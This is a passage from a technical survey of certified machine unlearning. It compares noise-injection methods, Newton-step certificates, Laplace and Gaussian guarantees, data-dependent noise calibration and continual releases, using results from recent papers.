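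*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that much of the saving over retraining can survive under a strict certificate. The proof covers any two starting points inside the ball, including random weights. Suppose that noisy fine-tuning and some ordinary training take the original model to 80% accuracy in 99% of runs. At ε = 1, the same procedure from random weights must also reach 80% in at least 97% of runs. Starting from random weights and using only the retain set is a form of retraining, so retraining can be just as fast. Dolgova and Stich do not present this argument as a strict impossibility, but it applies to any method that fixes the number of steps in advance and protects every possible starting point. If the certificates of Koloskova and colleagues held at ε = 1, their savings would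 be available from random weights too.

Dolgova and Stich also show that, for any fixed step size and clipping limits, this proof requires a minimum amount of noise per step, however many steps are taken.

### Adding noise to one block at a time

Their remedy has two parts. The first is to divide the weight space into k orthogonal blocks, by default random directions within each layer. The provider runs the noisy steps in one block at a time while freezing the others, then trains the whole network normally. Each block gets 1/k of the permitted Rényi divergence. A random block contains only about 1/√k of the length of the weights and gradients, so the clipping limits shrink by the same factor and the noise per weight can stay the same.

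This does not reduce the total noise, because every direction still receives its share of it, but with four blocks the noise vector of a single step is half as long. Before receiving more noise, the network can also adjust the next block to the damage in the previous one.

In the second part, Dolgova and Stich replace clipping the weights to C₀ with a different assumption in the certificate. They assume that, with probability 1 − ρ, the original and retrained models are at most Δ apart when both training runs use the same random seed and data order. They estimate Δ from ten pairs of training runs, setting it to 0.25 for random deletions with ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and to 50 for ResNet-18. The transformer starts from public pretrained weights, which helps explain why its two versions stay so close.

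Ten pairs are very few for this purpose. Even if all ten distances are below Δ, we can say with 95% confidence only that larger distances occur in less than 26% of cases. Any such failure probability adds to δ, which is supposed to be 10⁻⁵. Dolgova and Stich therefore describe their certificate as conditional on Δ. If a later estimate of Δ is higher, the provider can recalculate ε without repeating the unlearning, but ε can rise a lot, for example from 50 to about 140 if Δ doubles.

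With this calibration, both for the original method and for theirs, they deleted one digit from an MNIST network with 4.36 million weights:

| Method | ε | Accuracy on retained data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 99.8% | 89.3% |
| Noise in all weights | 75 | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| Noise by block | 75 | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| Noise in all weights | 90 | 38.2% | 34.8% |
| Noise by block | 90 | 98.1% | 88.5% |

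Test accuracy is below 90% even for the retrained model because the test set apparently still contains the deleted digit. The blocks prevented the collapse. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the transformer with two blocks fell to 38% during the noisy steps at ε = 50 and recovered to 89.7%. At ε = 30, it fell to 22% and recovered to 88.5%. Using more blocks, up to 32, made little difference to the final accuracy.

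These values of ε are far too large to be reassuring. At ε = 30, an outcome can be 10¹³ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. For ResNet-18, Dolgova and Stich used an ε of 165,000. After unlearning one class, the model's test accuracy averaged 83.8%, compared with 85.3% after retraining. Unlearning took less than a minute, compared with 44 minutes for retraining. The method works well as a heuristic, but at this ε its certificate provides essentially no guarantee.

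### Langevin noise on a ResNet

Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, tested what Langevin noise does to a larger network. WARP itself is a defence without a certificate. It moves the weights in ways that barely change predictions on retained data, so that someone who has the models from before and after a deletion learns less by comparing them. As a rival, Maheri and colleagues applied Langevin steps to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with the noise that Chien and colleagues' formulas prescribe for each ε. They then ran a strong membership attack on all the forgotten images and on the 5% that the model had memorised most:

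| Method | Test accuracy | Attack AUC, all forgotten images | Attack AUC, most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin noise, ε = 1 | 68.2% | 0.523 | 0.671 |
| Langevin noise, ε = 4 | 71.8% | 0.571 | 0.766 |
| Langevin noise, ε = 8 | 77.1% | 0.627 | 0.912 |
| Langevin noise, ε = 16 | 79.8% | 0.650 | 0.935 |
| WARP | 79.7% | 0.516 | 0.598 |

The noise-free unlearning methods in the same paper kept 80–82% accuracy. The noise for ε = 1 therefore lowered accuracy by at least 12 points and still left the most memorised images exposed. At about the same accuracy, WARP was far less vulnerable to the attack.

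Maheri and colleagues state that the ε values only label the noise level, because the conditions of the proof do not hold. The loss is not convex, and they trained the original model without noise. Their version also departs from Langevin unlearning by including gradients that raise the loss on the forget set, whereas the proof requires updates that do not use the deleted records. The experiment is good evidence about how this much noise affects a ResNet, but it doesn't test a valid certificate.

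### The distance to language models

None of these five works tested a language model. In their neural-network experiments, the smallest values of ε are for networks with about 20,000 trainable weights, and even there the listed noise supports an ε of about 7 instead of 1. For networks with millions of weights, the certificates have an ε of 30 or more and depend on an estimated distance. Koloskova and colleagues name the number of weights as a main obstacle to scaling their method, and Maheri and colleagues leave language models to future research.

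A model with a billion weights of around 0.02 each has a weight vector of length about 630. Keeping the noise to a tenth of that length limits its standard deviation to 0.002 per weight. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, noise of that size can mask a distance of only about 0.0005 between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models. A provider would have to prove that the two models are that close, which is less than a millionth of the length of the weight vector.

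Training with differential privacy from the start avoids the need for such a proof. However, the guarantee applies to a fixed unit, such as one passage of text, and a person's writing may fill many passages. Group privacy can cover them all, but the guarantee weakens quickly as their number grows.

Koloskova and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy in their experiment with the frozen ResNet-18. They trained the network on top with DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for differentially private training, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise at every step. Even with an ε of 50 and a forget set of only 0.5% of the data, it never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 50 passes. The experiment used a small image classifier and a guarantee covering groups of hundreds of records, so it does not show how accurate a language model with a guarantee for each passage would be.

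## 2025 to 2026: models with about as many parameters as data points

Having many weights causes problems even for linear models, for which the Newton step has a proven guarantee. The bounds of Guo, Sekhari and their colleagues can shrink as the dataset grows, provided the number of weights stays fixed. That assumption doesn't suit many datasets. For example, a classifier that judges film reviews by their words has one weight for every word in its vocabulary, so it may have as many weights as there are reviews. Two papers from 2025 analysed this case and reached opposite conclusions about whether one Newton step is enough, because they use different certificates and different noise.

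### Why the earlier bounds break down

In *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) study the proportional high-dimensional setting, in which the number of records n and the number of weights d grow together in a fixed ratio. They scale every input to a length of about 1. This keeps the model's scores around 1 in size however large d becomes, provided the individual weights are also around 1.

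Each record's loss curves only in the direction of its own input, so n records give the total loss of a model with d parameters an average curvature of about n/d per direction. When d is fixed, this average grows with n, and the weights depend less on any one record. When d grows in proportion to n, the average stays constant, and the flattest directions may get nearly all their curvature from the penalty. Deleting one record then moves the weights by a distance that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

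Sekhari and colleagues' bound on the residual divides by the cube of λ, the lowest curvature of the average loss. In this setting λ falls as 1/n, so the bound grows in proportion to n. For example, a model might have 10,000 weights and 10,000 training records, with L = 1, M = 0.1 and a penalty that adds a curvature of 1 to the total loss. The formula from the earlier section gives a residual of up to 500 for one deletion, although the weight vector has a length of only about 100.

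Deletion capacity also stops being useful when there are as many weights as records, because even the retrained model's loss on new data stays a fixed amount above the best possible. The capacity can therefore be zero even for retraining. Zou and colleagues instead measure accuracy by the average absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' losses on a new record. This loss gap can go to zero, but a small gap means only that the unlearned model performs about as well as the retrained one, which may perform poorly.

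### Two Newton steps under a strict certificate

Zou and colleagues analyse models whose loss depends on a score, such as linear, logistic and Poisson regression. They assume a smooth, convex loss, a strongly convex penalty and normally distributed inputs. They take one or more Newton steps and then add noise to the weights.

Their certificate sets δ to zero and, like that of Sekhari and colleagues, uses as its reference a retrained model with the same kind of noise added. The guarantee must hold for every forget set of up to m records, but it may fail on a fraction φ of datasets. The certificate has to allow these failures because the largest residual over all possible datasets can be infinite.

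φ accounts for the chance that the dataset itself is unlucky, whereas δ covers unlucky noise. A provider with an unlucky dataset may have no valid guarantee, however often it redraws the noise. The formula makes φ tiny for large datasets, but this holds only if the data follow the assumed distribution. A dataset full of near-duplicates, for example, would not be a typical draw from it.

Gaussian noise cannot meet a certificate with δ = 0, so Zou and colleagues use isotropic Laplace noise b, whose density is proportional to

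e^(−ε‖b‖/r)

where r is a bound on the residual. To draw it, the provider picks a random direction and then a random length, which averages dr/ε. The proof is short. By the triangle inequality, no point in weight space can be more than r closer to one model than to the other, so the two densities never differ by more than a factor of e^ε. If the residual exceeds r, the guarantee fails.

Leaving out powers of log n, their bounds on the residual are

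one step: √(m³/n)

two steps: m³/n

Each further Newton step squares the bound. For a fixed number of deletions m, the resulting bound on the loss gap goes to zero as n grows if two steps are taken, but not if only one is, even when m = 1. Two steps are enough as long as m grows more slowly than n^(1/7), and taking more steps extends the range up to n^(1/3). For a million records these powers are about 7 and 100, but the theorem describes rates of growth, and the actual limits depend on its constants. Beyond n^(1/3), the original model may be too far from the retrained one for the Newton steps to converge quickly.

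An upper bound can't prove that one step fails, since the true residual might be smaller. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on simulations to show that the one-step bound has the right dependence on n.

### Why the residual is small but the noise is large

The first Newton step is much more accurate than the worst-case formulas predict. Its error depends on how much the retained records' scores change, and Guo and colleagues' bound allows every score to change by the full length of the step. But two independent inputs in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a step of length about 1, taken to remove one record, changes each other record's score by only about 1/√n. The Hessian changes by a similarly small amount, which leaves a residual of about 1/√n. The second step starts from this residual and roughly squares the error.

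For 10,000 records, the residual r after one step is then about 0.01 if all constants are 1. The residual alone would hardly affect predictions, but the noise that hides it has a component in each of the d dimensions. Laplace noise has a length of about dr/ε, or 100 for ε = 1, which is as long as the weight vector.

A new record's input points in a direction unrelated to the noise, so the noise changes its score by about the length of the noise divided by √d. For Laplace noise that is

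(dr/ε)/√d = √d·r/ε

With r = 1/√n and d = n, the change in each score due to noise equals 1/ε for every n. A larger dataset shrinks the residual, but the extra dimensions exactly cancel that benefit. At ε = 1, the noise in each score is about as large as the score. After a second step, r is about 1/n and the change falls to 1/(ε√n), which approaches zero as n grows.

The second step requires computing and inverting a new Hessian. Zou and colleagues found that retraining with Newton's method took between 4 and 20 steps, so two steps save 50–90% of the computation. That is far less than the savings Guo and colleagues reported, because retraining is fast in this setting.

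### A certificate stated as test errors

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) shares three of its five authors with the earlier paper and makes nearly the same assumptions, but reaches a different result. It defines the guarantee by the error rates of an attacker who tests whether a model came from unlearning or from the reference procedure. A false alarm is reporting unlearning when the model came from the reference procedure, and a miss is the reverse.

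For each false-alarm rate α, the trade-off function T(α) is the lowest miss rate that any attacker's test can achieve. If the two distributions are identical, the attacker can only guess, so T(α) = 1 − α. The closer the function is to that line, the better the protection.

An unlearning algorithm is Gaussian certified with parameter μ if, for every α,

T(α) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The right-hand side is the trade-off function for two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 whose centres are μ apart. The condition must also hold with the two distributions exchanged, and again it may fail on a fraction φ of datasets. For μ = 1 and 5% false alarms, the attacker misses at least 74% of unlearned models and so detects at most 26%. Dong and colleagues introduced μ for differential privacy. Pandey and colleagues write it as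 ε, which makes it easy to confuse with the ε in the other definitions.

Gaussian noise fits this certificate exactly. If the residual is at most r and each weight receives noise with standard deviation σ, then μ = r/σ. This holds for any number of weights d, because only noise along the line between the two models affects how well an attacker can tell them apart. To reach a chosen μ, the provider sets σ to r/μ. The length of the noise is then about √d·r/μ, but a new record's score changes by only about r/μ, with no factor of √d.

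After one Newton step, r is still about 1/√n, so the loss gap now goes to zero. Pandey and colleagues prove that the gap is at most on the order of m²/√n, ignoring powers of log n. One step is therefore enough if m grows more slowly than n^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million records. Sekhari and colleagues proposed the algorithm in 2021, but the proof that it works when d is comparable to n is new.

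### How both results can hold

The two papers use the same Newton step and nearly the same bound on its residual. The table shows what happens afterwards when n = d, ε and μ are 1, and all other constants are 1:

| Records and weights | Noise | Newton steps | Residual | Length of the noise | Change in a new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Laplace | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | Laplace | 2 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |
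| 10,000 | Gaussian | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | Laplace | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | Laplace | 2 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | Gaussian | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

Laplace noise is longer by a factor of √d because a certificate with δ = 0 has to cover every outcome, however unlikely. The two densities differ by the full factor e^ε only where the noise points along the line between the two models. For noise at an angle θ to that line, the logarithm of their ratio is about ε·cos θ. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given line, so cos θ is typically about 0.01, and the chance that it exceeds 0.5 is below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

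In practice, the Laplace noise therefore protects far more than its ε indicates. With one step and 10,000 weights, its standard deviation along the line is about 1, a hundred times the residual. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best attack would detect unlearning about 5.1% of the time, whereas ε = 1 allows up to 13.6%. Pandey and colleagues cite a general version of this result, that many kinds of isotropic noise behave almost like Gaussian noise in high dimensions.

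They conclude that certificates based on ε are suboptimal and that Gaussian certificates should replace them. The evidence supports this for δ = 0, but much less for ordinary (ε, δ) certificates. Gaussian noise that satisfies a given μ also satisfies a family of (ε, δ) pairs, so restating the guarantee in terms of μ does not reduce the noise. It does avoid the loss from imprecise formulas, and μ alone describes the attacker's options at every false-alarm rate.

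Values of μ and ε are not directly comparable, since μ = 1 corresponds to an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Reaching ε = 1 at that δ requires 3.73 times the noise of μ = 1, by Balle and Wang's exact condition. The change in score in the first Gaussian row of the table would then be 0.037 instead of 0.01, still far below the 1 that Laplace noise causes. One step therefore also works with an ordinary (ε, δ) certificate, and the conflict between the papers is about whether the provider accepts a tiny positive δ.

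### What the simulations found

Zou and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 904 to 5,705 weights, using half as many records as weights, the same number, or twice as many. When they removed one record and retrained, the distance the weights moved showed no clear trend with size. The residual after one step fell as about n^(−0.5), which matches their theorem and supports the claim that one step with Laplace noise fails. After two steps it fell as about n^(−1.5), faster than the n^(−1) they could prove.

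In a separate test, they deleted m records, with m between 1 and 400, from a model with 2,000 weights and 1,800 records. The residual grew roughly in proportion to m after one step and to m² after two, so the proven rates of m^1.5 and m³ look pessimistic. They repeated the test on 25,000 IMDb film reviews with 12,610 weights and reported that the predictions still seemed to hold, even though word counts are mostly zeros and far from normally distributed.

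Zou and colleagues could not set the noise from the theorem, because its constants can be intractable or very large. They measured the residual for 100 random forget sets and scaled up the largest value, which gives an estimate rather than a proven bound. This also requires retraining 100 models, so a provider that saves 50–90% of the work of retraining on each deletion would need 110 to 200 deletions to make up for it. With this noise and ε = 0.1, the loss gap after two steps shrank as the problem size grew, while one step damaged predictions badly. Guo and colleagues' method, run for comparison with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, also produced losses that scattered away from those of retraining, though apparently less widely than one step with Laplace noise. Zou and colleagues suggest that this method may benefit from adding its random term to the loss, which gives the noise a better shape.

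Pandey and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise after a single step, with n = d and both ε and μ at 0.75. They fitted the loss gap on new records to a power of the model's size, and then to a power of the number of deletions:

| What varied | Held fixed | Exponent, Laplace | Exponent, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, 500 to 5,000 | 1 deletion | 0.03 | −0.47 |
| | 5 deletions | −0.03 | −0.54 |
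| | 10 deletions | −0.01 | −0.51 |
| Deletions, 5 to 50 | Size 500 | 0.26 | 1.37 |
| | Size 1,500 | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| | Size 2,500 | 0.24 | 1.44 |

An exponent of −0.5 means a model ten times as large has a gap about a third as big. The Laplace gap did not change with size, as the calculation above predicts. Doubling the number of deletions multiplied the Gaussian gap by about 2.6, compared with 4 under the proven bound. The Laplace gap grew more slowly with m but was much larger throughout.

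These results confirm the trends, but they exaggerate the difference between the two methods at equal protection. A μ of 0.75 corresponds to an ε of about 3.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and lowering that ε to 0.75 would take about 3.6 times the noise. The extra noise would change the height of the Gaussian curve but not its slope, and at 5,000 weights Gaussian noise is shorter by a factor of about 70. For more than one deletion, the tests also covered only 1,000 random forget sets of each size, whereas a certificate must cover the worst set too.

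In slides for a conference talk, Pandey and colleagues (2026) add two tests on real data, comparing Laplace noise, an (ε, δ) certificate and the Gaussian certificate. On IMDb reviews, with 3,161 weights and 1,579 records, the Gaussian certificate gave the smallest loss gap. On MNIST, with 784 weights and 1,200 records, all three gave similar gaps of roughly 3 or more. A classifier that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of 2.30, so none of the methods preserved a useful model. The charts compare the methods at the same parameter value, where the Gaussian certificate gives a weaker guarantee, which partly explains its lead on IMDb.

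### From linear models to deep networks

The results apply most directly to a linear classifier on top of a frozen network pretrained on public data. Such a classifier often has about as many weights as there are private records, and its loss is convex.

A better bound alone would not extend both papers' results to all the weights of a network, because the small residual after the first step depends on the deleted record's input being independent of the retained ones. A network trained on all the records learns its internal features partly from the deleted record, which removes this independence. Deep networks can also have far more weights than training records, whereas both papers fix the ratio between the two.

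Pandey and colleagues expect a similar proof to work for some non-convex losses, perhaps with fewer deletions. The proof would require that the retrained model stay in the same valley as the original and that the loss be strongly convex throughout that valley. They leave open whether either condition holds for transformers or multilayer perceptrons. Zhang and colleagues measured a large distance between original and retrained weights on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the first condition can fail.

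Both methods also need the full Hessian, which is manageable for the 12,610 weights of the IMDb model but not for a large network. Zou and colleagues mention SOUL, a second-order method for language models that keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian and takes many steps. Experiments support SOUL, but it has no certificate.

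## 2026: less noise for the same guarantee

Most of the certificates described so far use more noise than unlearning requires. They set the noise level for the worst possible dataset, as differential privacy does, and often add the same amount in every direction. Work from 2026 instead fits the noise to the retain set, the deleted record, the shape of the residual, or a series of releases.

### Noise that depends on the retain set

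Suppose the company of 26 handles Rick's deletion by leaving the published average as it is and adding noise. Differential privacy scales this noise to the largest change one record could make to the average of any company that size. That is about $38,500, when 25 people earn nothing and one earns $1 million. But Rick's 25 colleagues earn $500,000 on average. Adding any salary between zero and $1 million to theirs moves the average by at most $500,000/26, or about $19,200, so half the noise gives the same guarantee.

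Heinzler and colleagues call this smaller quantity retain sensitivity. For a retain set R and up to m deletions, it is

RS(R) = the largest ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖ over all sets Z of at most m records

Here f is what the provider would release before adding noise. If the provider also updates the model, f(R ∪ Z) is the result of training on R ∪ Z and then deleting Z. Global sensitivity, which differential privacy uses, takes the largest value over all possible R as well.

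Differential privacy does not allow noise that depends on the data in this way, because the amount of noise can itself reveal a record. For example, the median of four salaries of 0, 500, 500 and 1,000 (in thousands of dollars) stays at 500 if any one record is added or removed. Noise fitted to this dataset would be zero, so the company would publish exactly 500. If one of the 500s is removed, the median is still 500, but adding another salary of 0 would then lower it to 250, so the smaller dataset needs noise. Anyone who sees exactly 500 can therefore tell that the second 500 was in the dataset.

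Unlearning avoids the problem because the two runs in its definition share a retain set. If the company deletes one of the 500s, the unlearning run and the retraining run both have access to the salaries 0, 500 and 1,000 when they add noise. Both can compute the retain sensitivity of 250 and add the same amount of noise.

Most of the proof is the usual argument for the Gaussian mechanism. The two outputs are at most RS(R) apart before noise, and both receive the noise that the mechanism prescribes for a sensitivity of RS(R). The proof uses Sekhari and colleagues' reference, in which the retrained model also goes through the unlearning algorithm and receives its noise. Heinzler and colleagues add that isotropic Gaussian noise has to be large enough to hide a gap of RS(R), because some forget set moves the output that far.

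The noise level must come from the retain set alone. A provider might prefer to set it by how far deleting any m of the full dataset's actual records could move the output. But that distance depends on the forget set, which is not available to the retraining run, so the unlearning and retraining runs could end up with different noise.

How much this reduces the noise depends on the data. One test used the total weight of the lightest set of links that connects every point in a network. In a network of migration within Austria, three quarters of the links weigh 6 or less, but the heaviest weighs 28,010. Global sensitivity has to allow for such outliers, and the retain sensitivity was orders of magnitude smaller. In a network of Bitcoin traders, where the weights run from 1 to 21, the two sensitivities were nearly equal.

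Retain sensitivity also strengthens the guarantee for some models that already have noise added for differential privacy. Suppose a provider added enough Gaussian noise to the finished weights to give ε = 1 for one record, and the retain sensitivity for ten records is a tenth of the global sensitivity. The model then already satisfies the unlearning guarantee for ten deletions at ε = 1 with the same δ, whereas group privacy guaranteed nothing for ten records in the earlier example.

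### The curvature of the retained data

For a trained model, the sensitivity depends mainly on curvature. Sekhari and colleagues' noise formula uses λ, a lower bound on curvature that holds for every dataset and usually comes from the penalty alone. Heinzler and colleagues replace it with λ_R, the lowest curvature of the loss on the actual retain set, penalty included. The bound on the residual after a Newton step is inversely proportional to the cube of this curvature, so the noise shrinks by a factor of (λ/λ_R)³, while the update stays the same. If λ is 0.001, λ_R is 0.01 and the other values match the earlier example (L = 1, M = 0.1 and n = 10,000), the noise for one deletion at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ falls a thousandfold, from 2.4 per weight to 0.0024. The factor compares two upper bounds, so the true sensitivities may be closer together.

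Higher curvature helps Descent-to-Delete because the deletion moves the minimum less and each gradient step closes more of the gap. In the same example, the number of steps needed to reduce the gap to 0.0005 falls from 665 to about 40.

These savings matter because providers usually choose λ for accuracy, and the best value is often small. Without any penalty, the worst-case bound is infinite, while the bound from the retain set stays finite as long as the retained inputs vary in every direction. For logistic regression,

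λ_R = λ + C·v

where v is the mean square of the retained inputs along the direction in which it is smallest, and C is the lowest curvature of the logistic loss at any score the model can produce. If inputs and weight vectors have length at most 1, C is about 0.197.

The experiments used 10,000 MNIST images and asked a classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Some combinations of the 784 pixels hardly vary, which makes v almost zero. Heinzler and colleagues therefore replaced the pixels with 15 to 50 random combinations of them, a step called random projection. With 15 combinations v was 0.0251, and with 50 it was only 0.0002. For λ = 0.0001 and weights of length at most 1, the formula then cuts the Newton noise by a factor of about 130,000 in the first case and about 3 in the second. (The Newton experiments allowed longer weight vectors and computed a limit on their length from the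 retain set.)

The experiments deleted one record at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. When λ was small, the Newton method predicted almost at random with the worst-case noise. With noise fitted to the retain set, it came close to the accuracy of retraining, especially with fewer combinations. At large λ the worst-case noise did little harm, but the model was often less accurate to begin with. Descent-to-Delete showed the same pattern, but with 50 combinations, a squared-error loss and a small λ, even 1,000 steps did not restore its accuracy.

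The retrained models in this comparison used the same projected images, so the results don't show how much accuracy was lost to the projection. The provider needs the whole retain set and has to compute λ_R for each deletion, and the paper leaves open how to do that efficiently. The method also doesn't help with a deep network whose loss is flat or curves downward somewhere, since λ_R is then zero or negative.

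### Certificates for a single request

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, let the noise depend on the deleted record as well. In the company of 26, Rick moved the average by $5,000. Hiding that takes noise of about $24,200, compared with $93,000 under retain sensitivity and $186,000 under global sensitivity. A colleague on $510,000 moved the average by $200, and noise of $970 would hide that.

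Their method trains by gradient descent and unlearns by taking K noisy steps on the retain set, as Langevin unlearning does. The analysis compares the training run with an imaginary one that never had the record. In each step, the record pushes the two runs apart by at most the step size η times the length of the record's gradient. If the loss is convex and the steps are small enough, the step also multiplies the existing gap by some c ≤ 1. The provider can therefore keep a running bound on the gap for each record:

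new bound = c · old bound + η · ‖gradient of the record's loss‖

The provider therefore stores only one number per record, which determines how much noise the K steps need when a deletion request arrives. Training adds no noise, so the model loses no accuracy unless someone requests a deletion. To delete several records, the provider can add up their bounds, though the sum overstates the gap when the records' gradients partly cancel.

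If training is noisy, the gradients become random. In that case, Benarroch and colleagues give bounds only for ridge regression, and these hold with high probability instead of always.

One experiment used ridge regression to predict how far each patch of an indoor photograph was from the camera. The inputs came from DINOv2, a public image network that was kept frozen. The data had 38,400 patches, and the regression had 1,537 weights. At ε = 1, the median noise level fitted to a patch was 11 times smaller than the level that covers every patch in the training set. For 98.9% of patches, the fitted noise was at most half that level.

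Five patches served for the comparison of accuracy, ranging from easy to hard to delete. The table gives the typical prediction error at ε = 0.1:

| Method | Error after deletion |
|---|---|
| Noise fitted to the patch | 0.8–3.0 m for most patches |
| Same method, one bound for all patches | 4.5 m |
| Langevin unlearning | 5.4 m |
| Differential privacy during training | 3.7–3.9 m |

An error of 3 metres is large for a room, so a guarantee this strict still greatly reduces accuracy for the harder patches. Each request also removed only one patch, whereas deleting a whole photograph would mean removing 256.

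Benarroch and colleagues' certificate holds for a model whose training stopped early, a case where a Newton step works badly. For squared-error losses, the Newton step is exact only if the original model was at its minimum. After 1,000 training steps the model had not reached that minimum, and Guo and colleagues' certificate, which relies on a Newton step, gave an ε of about 4,000. With noise of the same scale and one unlearning step, Benarroch and colleagues reached values between about 1 and 10. The Newton step gave comparable values only after 5,000 or more training steps.

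In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. Their definition fixes the dataset and the request, then compares two runs with the same noise level. The reference run never trains on the deleted record, but its noise level depends on that record, so an observer who learns the level can infer how much influence the record had. In the company example, noise of $24,200 implies a shift of $5,000, so someone who knows the other 25 salaries can conclude that the deleted one was either $630,000 or $370,000. Retain sensitivity does not leak information this way, because the noise is the same whichever records the company deletes.

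Benarroch and colleagues treat the noise level as public and prove that hiding it completely would require the worst-case level for nearly every request. As a compromise, the provider can fix a list of levels in advance, each twice the one before, and round the noise up to the next level on the list. Seven levels cover their dataset, so the choice of level reveals less than 3 bits about the request, and rounding up at most doubles the noise. The certificate covers only one request, so a series of deletions needs a separate analysis.

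### Newton steps with shaped noise

The three calibrations above change how much noise the provider adds. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, also change its shape. They study linear models, which depend on each record only through its score. Let B be the sum of xxᵀ over the inputs x of all retained records. If the weights change by v, then

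vᵀBv = the sum of (x·v)² over the retained records

which is the total squared change in their scores. The provider bounds the square root of this quantity by some r and adds noise drawn from N(0, σ²B⁻¹), with

σ = r · 2√(2 ln(2/δ)) / ε

The noise is small in directions where the retained inputs are large, because changing the weights there would alter many scores, and larger in directions where a change has little effect. The proof stretches weight space so that B becomes the identity matrix. The noise is then isotropic and the residual has length at most r, so the standard argument applies. B depends on the data, which would be a problem for differential privacy, but here both runs can compute it from the retain set they share.

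The update before the noise is a series of damped Newton steps:

new w = w − (H + M·g·B)⁻¹ · gradient

H is the Hessian on the retain set, including the penalty, and g is the size of the gradient, measured in a way that matches B. In this paper, M bounds the third derivative of the loss relative to the second, and it equals 1 for the logistic loss. The damping is strong far from the minimum, where the quadratic approximation is poor, and fades as the gradient shrinks. A constant damping term, as in the earlier methods for deep networks, makes every step too short.

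Doikov and Koloskova prove that these steps converge even if the retrained model is far away. One part of the number of steps grows with the share of the data that the provider deletes and with how badly the original model fits the deleted records. The other part grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so making the residual and the noise a thousand times smaller takes a modest number of extra steps. Their bound for plain gradient descent also grows with the size of the inputs.

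The convergence proof covers linear models with squared-error, logistic or exponential losses and a sufficiently convex penalty. B must also be invertible, which it is not when there are more weights than retained records. For non-linear models, the paper suggests replacing B with the Hessian at the starting weights. But the certificate does not carry over directly, because it needs the same B in both runs, and the starting weights of the unlearning run depend on the forget set. The paper has no experiments, so it does not show how much accuracy the shaped noise saves on real data.

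### Matching the noise to the error

Guo and colleagues' random term b is another source of shaped noise. It has the same size in every direction, but it acts on the loss, and its effect on the weights follows from the quadratic approximation. Near the minimum w* of the loss without b,

L(w) + b·w ≈ L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*) + b·w

Setting the gradient to zero gives H(w − w*) + b = 0, so w = w* − H⁻¹b. If b has covariance σ²I, the weights have covariance σ²H⁻². The certificate does not rely on this approximation, which only describes the noise in weight space.

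In a direction with curvature h, the variance of this noise is proportional to h⁻². Golatkar and colleagues' first formula, B^(−1/2) with B as the Hessian, gives a variance proportional to h^(−1/2). Doikov and Koloskova's B⁻¹ gives one proportional to h⁻¹ when their B is proportional to the Hessian, as it is for an unpenalised squared-error loss. The variance of isotropic noise does not depend on h.

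The table compares the four on a quadratic loss with curvatures 100 and 1. Each column makes a different assumption about the gap between the unlearned and retrained weights. The noise is just large enough that the gap never exceeds one standard deviation of it. In the second column, this holds only on average. The entries are the resulting increases in loss:

| Variance of the noise | Gap has length at most 1 | Gap has length about 1, in a random direction | Gap raises the loss by at most ½ | Leftover gradient has length at most 1 |
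|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Proportional to h^(−1/2) | 55 | 30.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Proportional to h⁻¹ | 100 | 50.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Proportional to h⁻² | 5,050 | 2,525 | 50.5 | 0.5 |

Each noise shape performs best in one column. As before, isotropic noise is best if the provider knows only the length of the gap, and the h^(−1/2) shape is best if an average over random directions is good enough. A bound on the increase in loss limits the gap to 0.1 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one, so the h⁻¹ shape is best. A bound on the leftover gradient lowers the limit in the steep direction to 0.01, so the h⁻² shape is best.

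Noise with the wrong shape can be much worse than isotropic noise, as the first column shows. The shape should therefore depend on what the proof bounds, which for a Newton step is the leftover gradient. Sekhari and colleagues convert this gradient into a distance, which treats every direction as if it were the flattest. They then need isotropic noise, which the table shows is worse by a factor of 100 in this small example.

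### Noise across a series of releases

If a provider publishes a new model after each deletion, adding fresh, independent noise each time, an attacker can average the releases. Averaging partly cancels the noise but not residuals that point in the same direction, so each release needs more noise than it would on its own.

*Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) works out how much more, and how to avoid it. It extends Gaussian certifiability, with its single parameter μ, from one model to the whole series. The provider sets a cap of M deletions and retrains once requests exceed it. Each update takes one Newton step from the original model to remove all the records deleted so far, so the residual after t deletions is at most about a·t² for some constant a.

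For fresh noise with standard deviation τ in every release, the squares of the ratios of residual to noise must add up to at most μ². Deleting one record at a time then requires

τ² = a²(1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + M⁴)/μ² ≈ a²M⁵/(5μ²)

A single release after M deletions needs a noise variance of only a²M⁴/μ², so repeated releases need about M/5 times the variance. For M = 100, the exact sum gives a factor of 20.5, or about 4.5 times the standard deviation.

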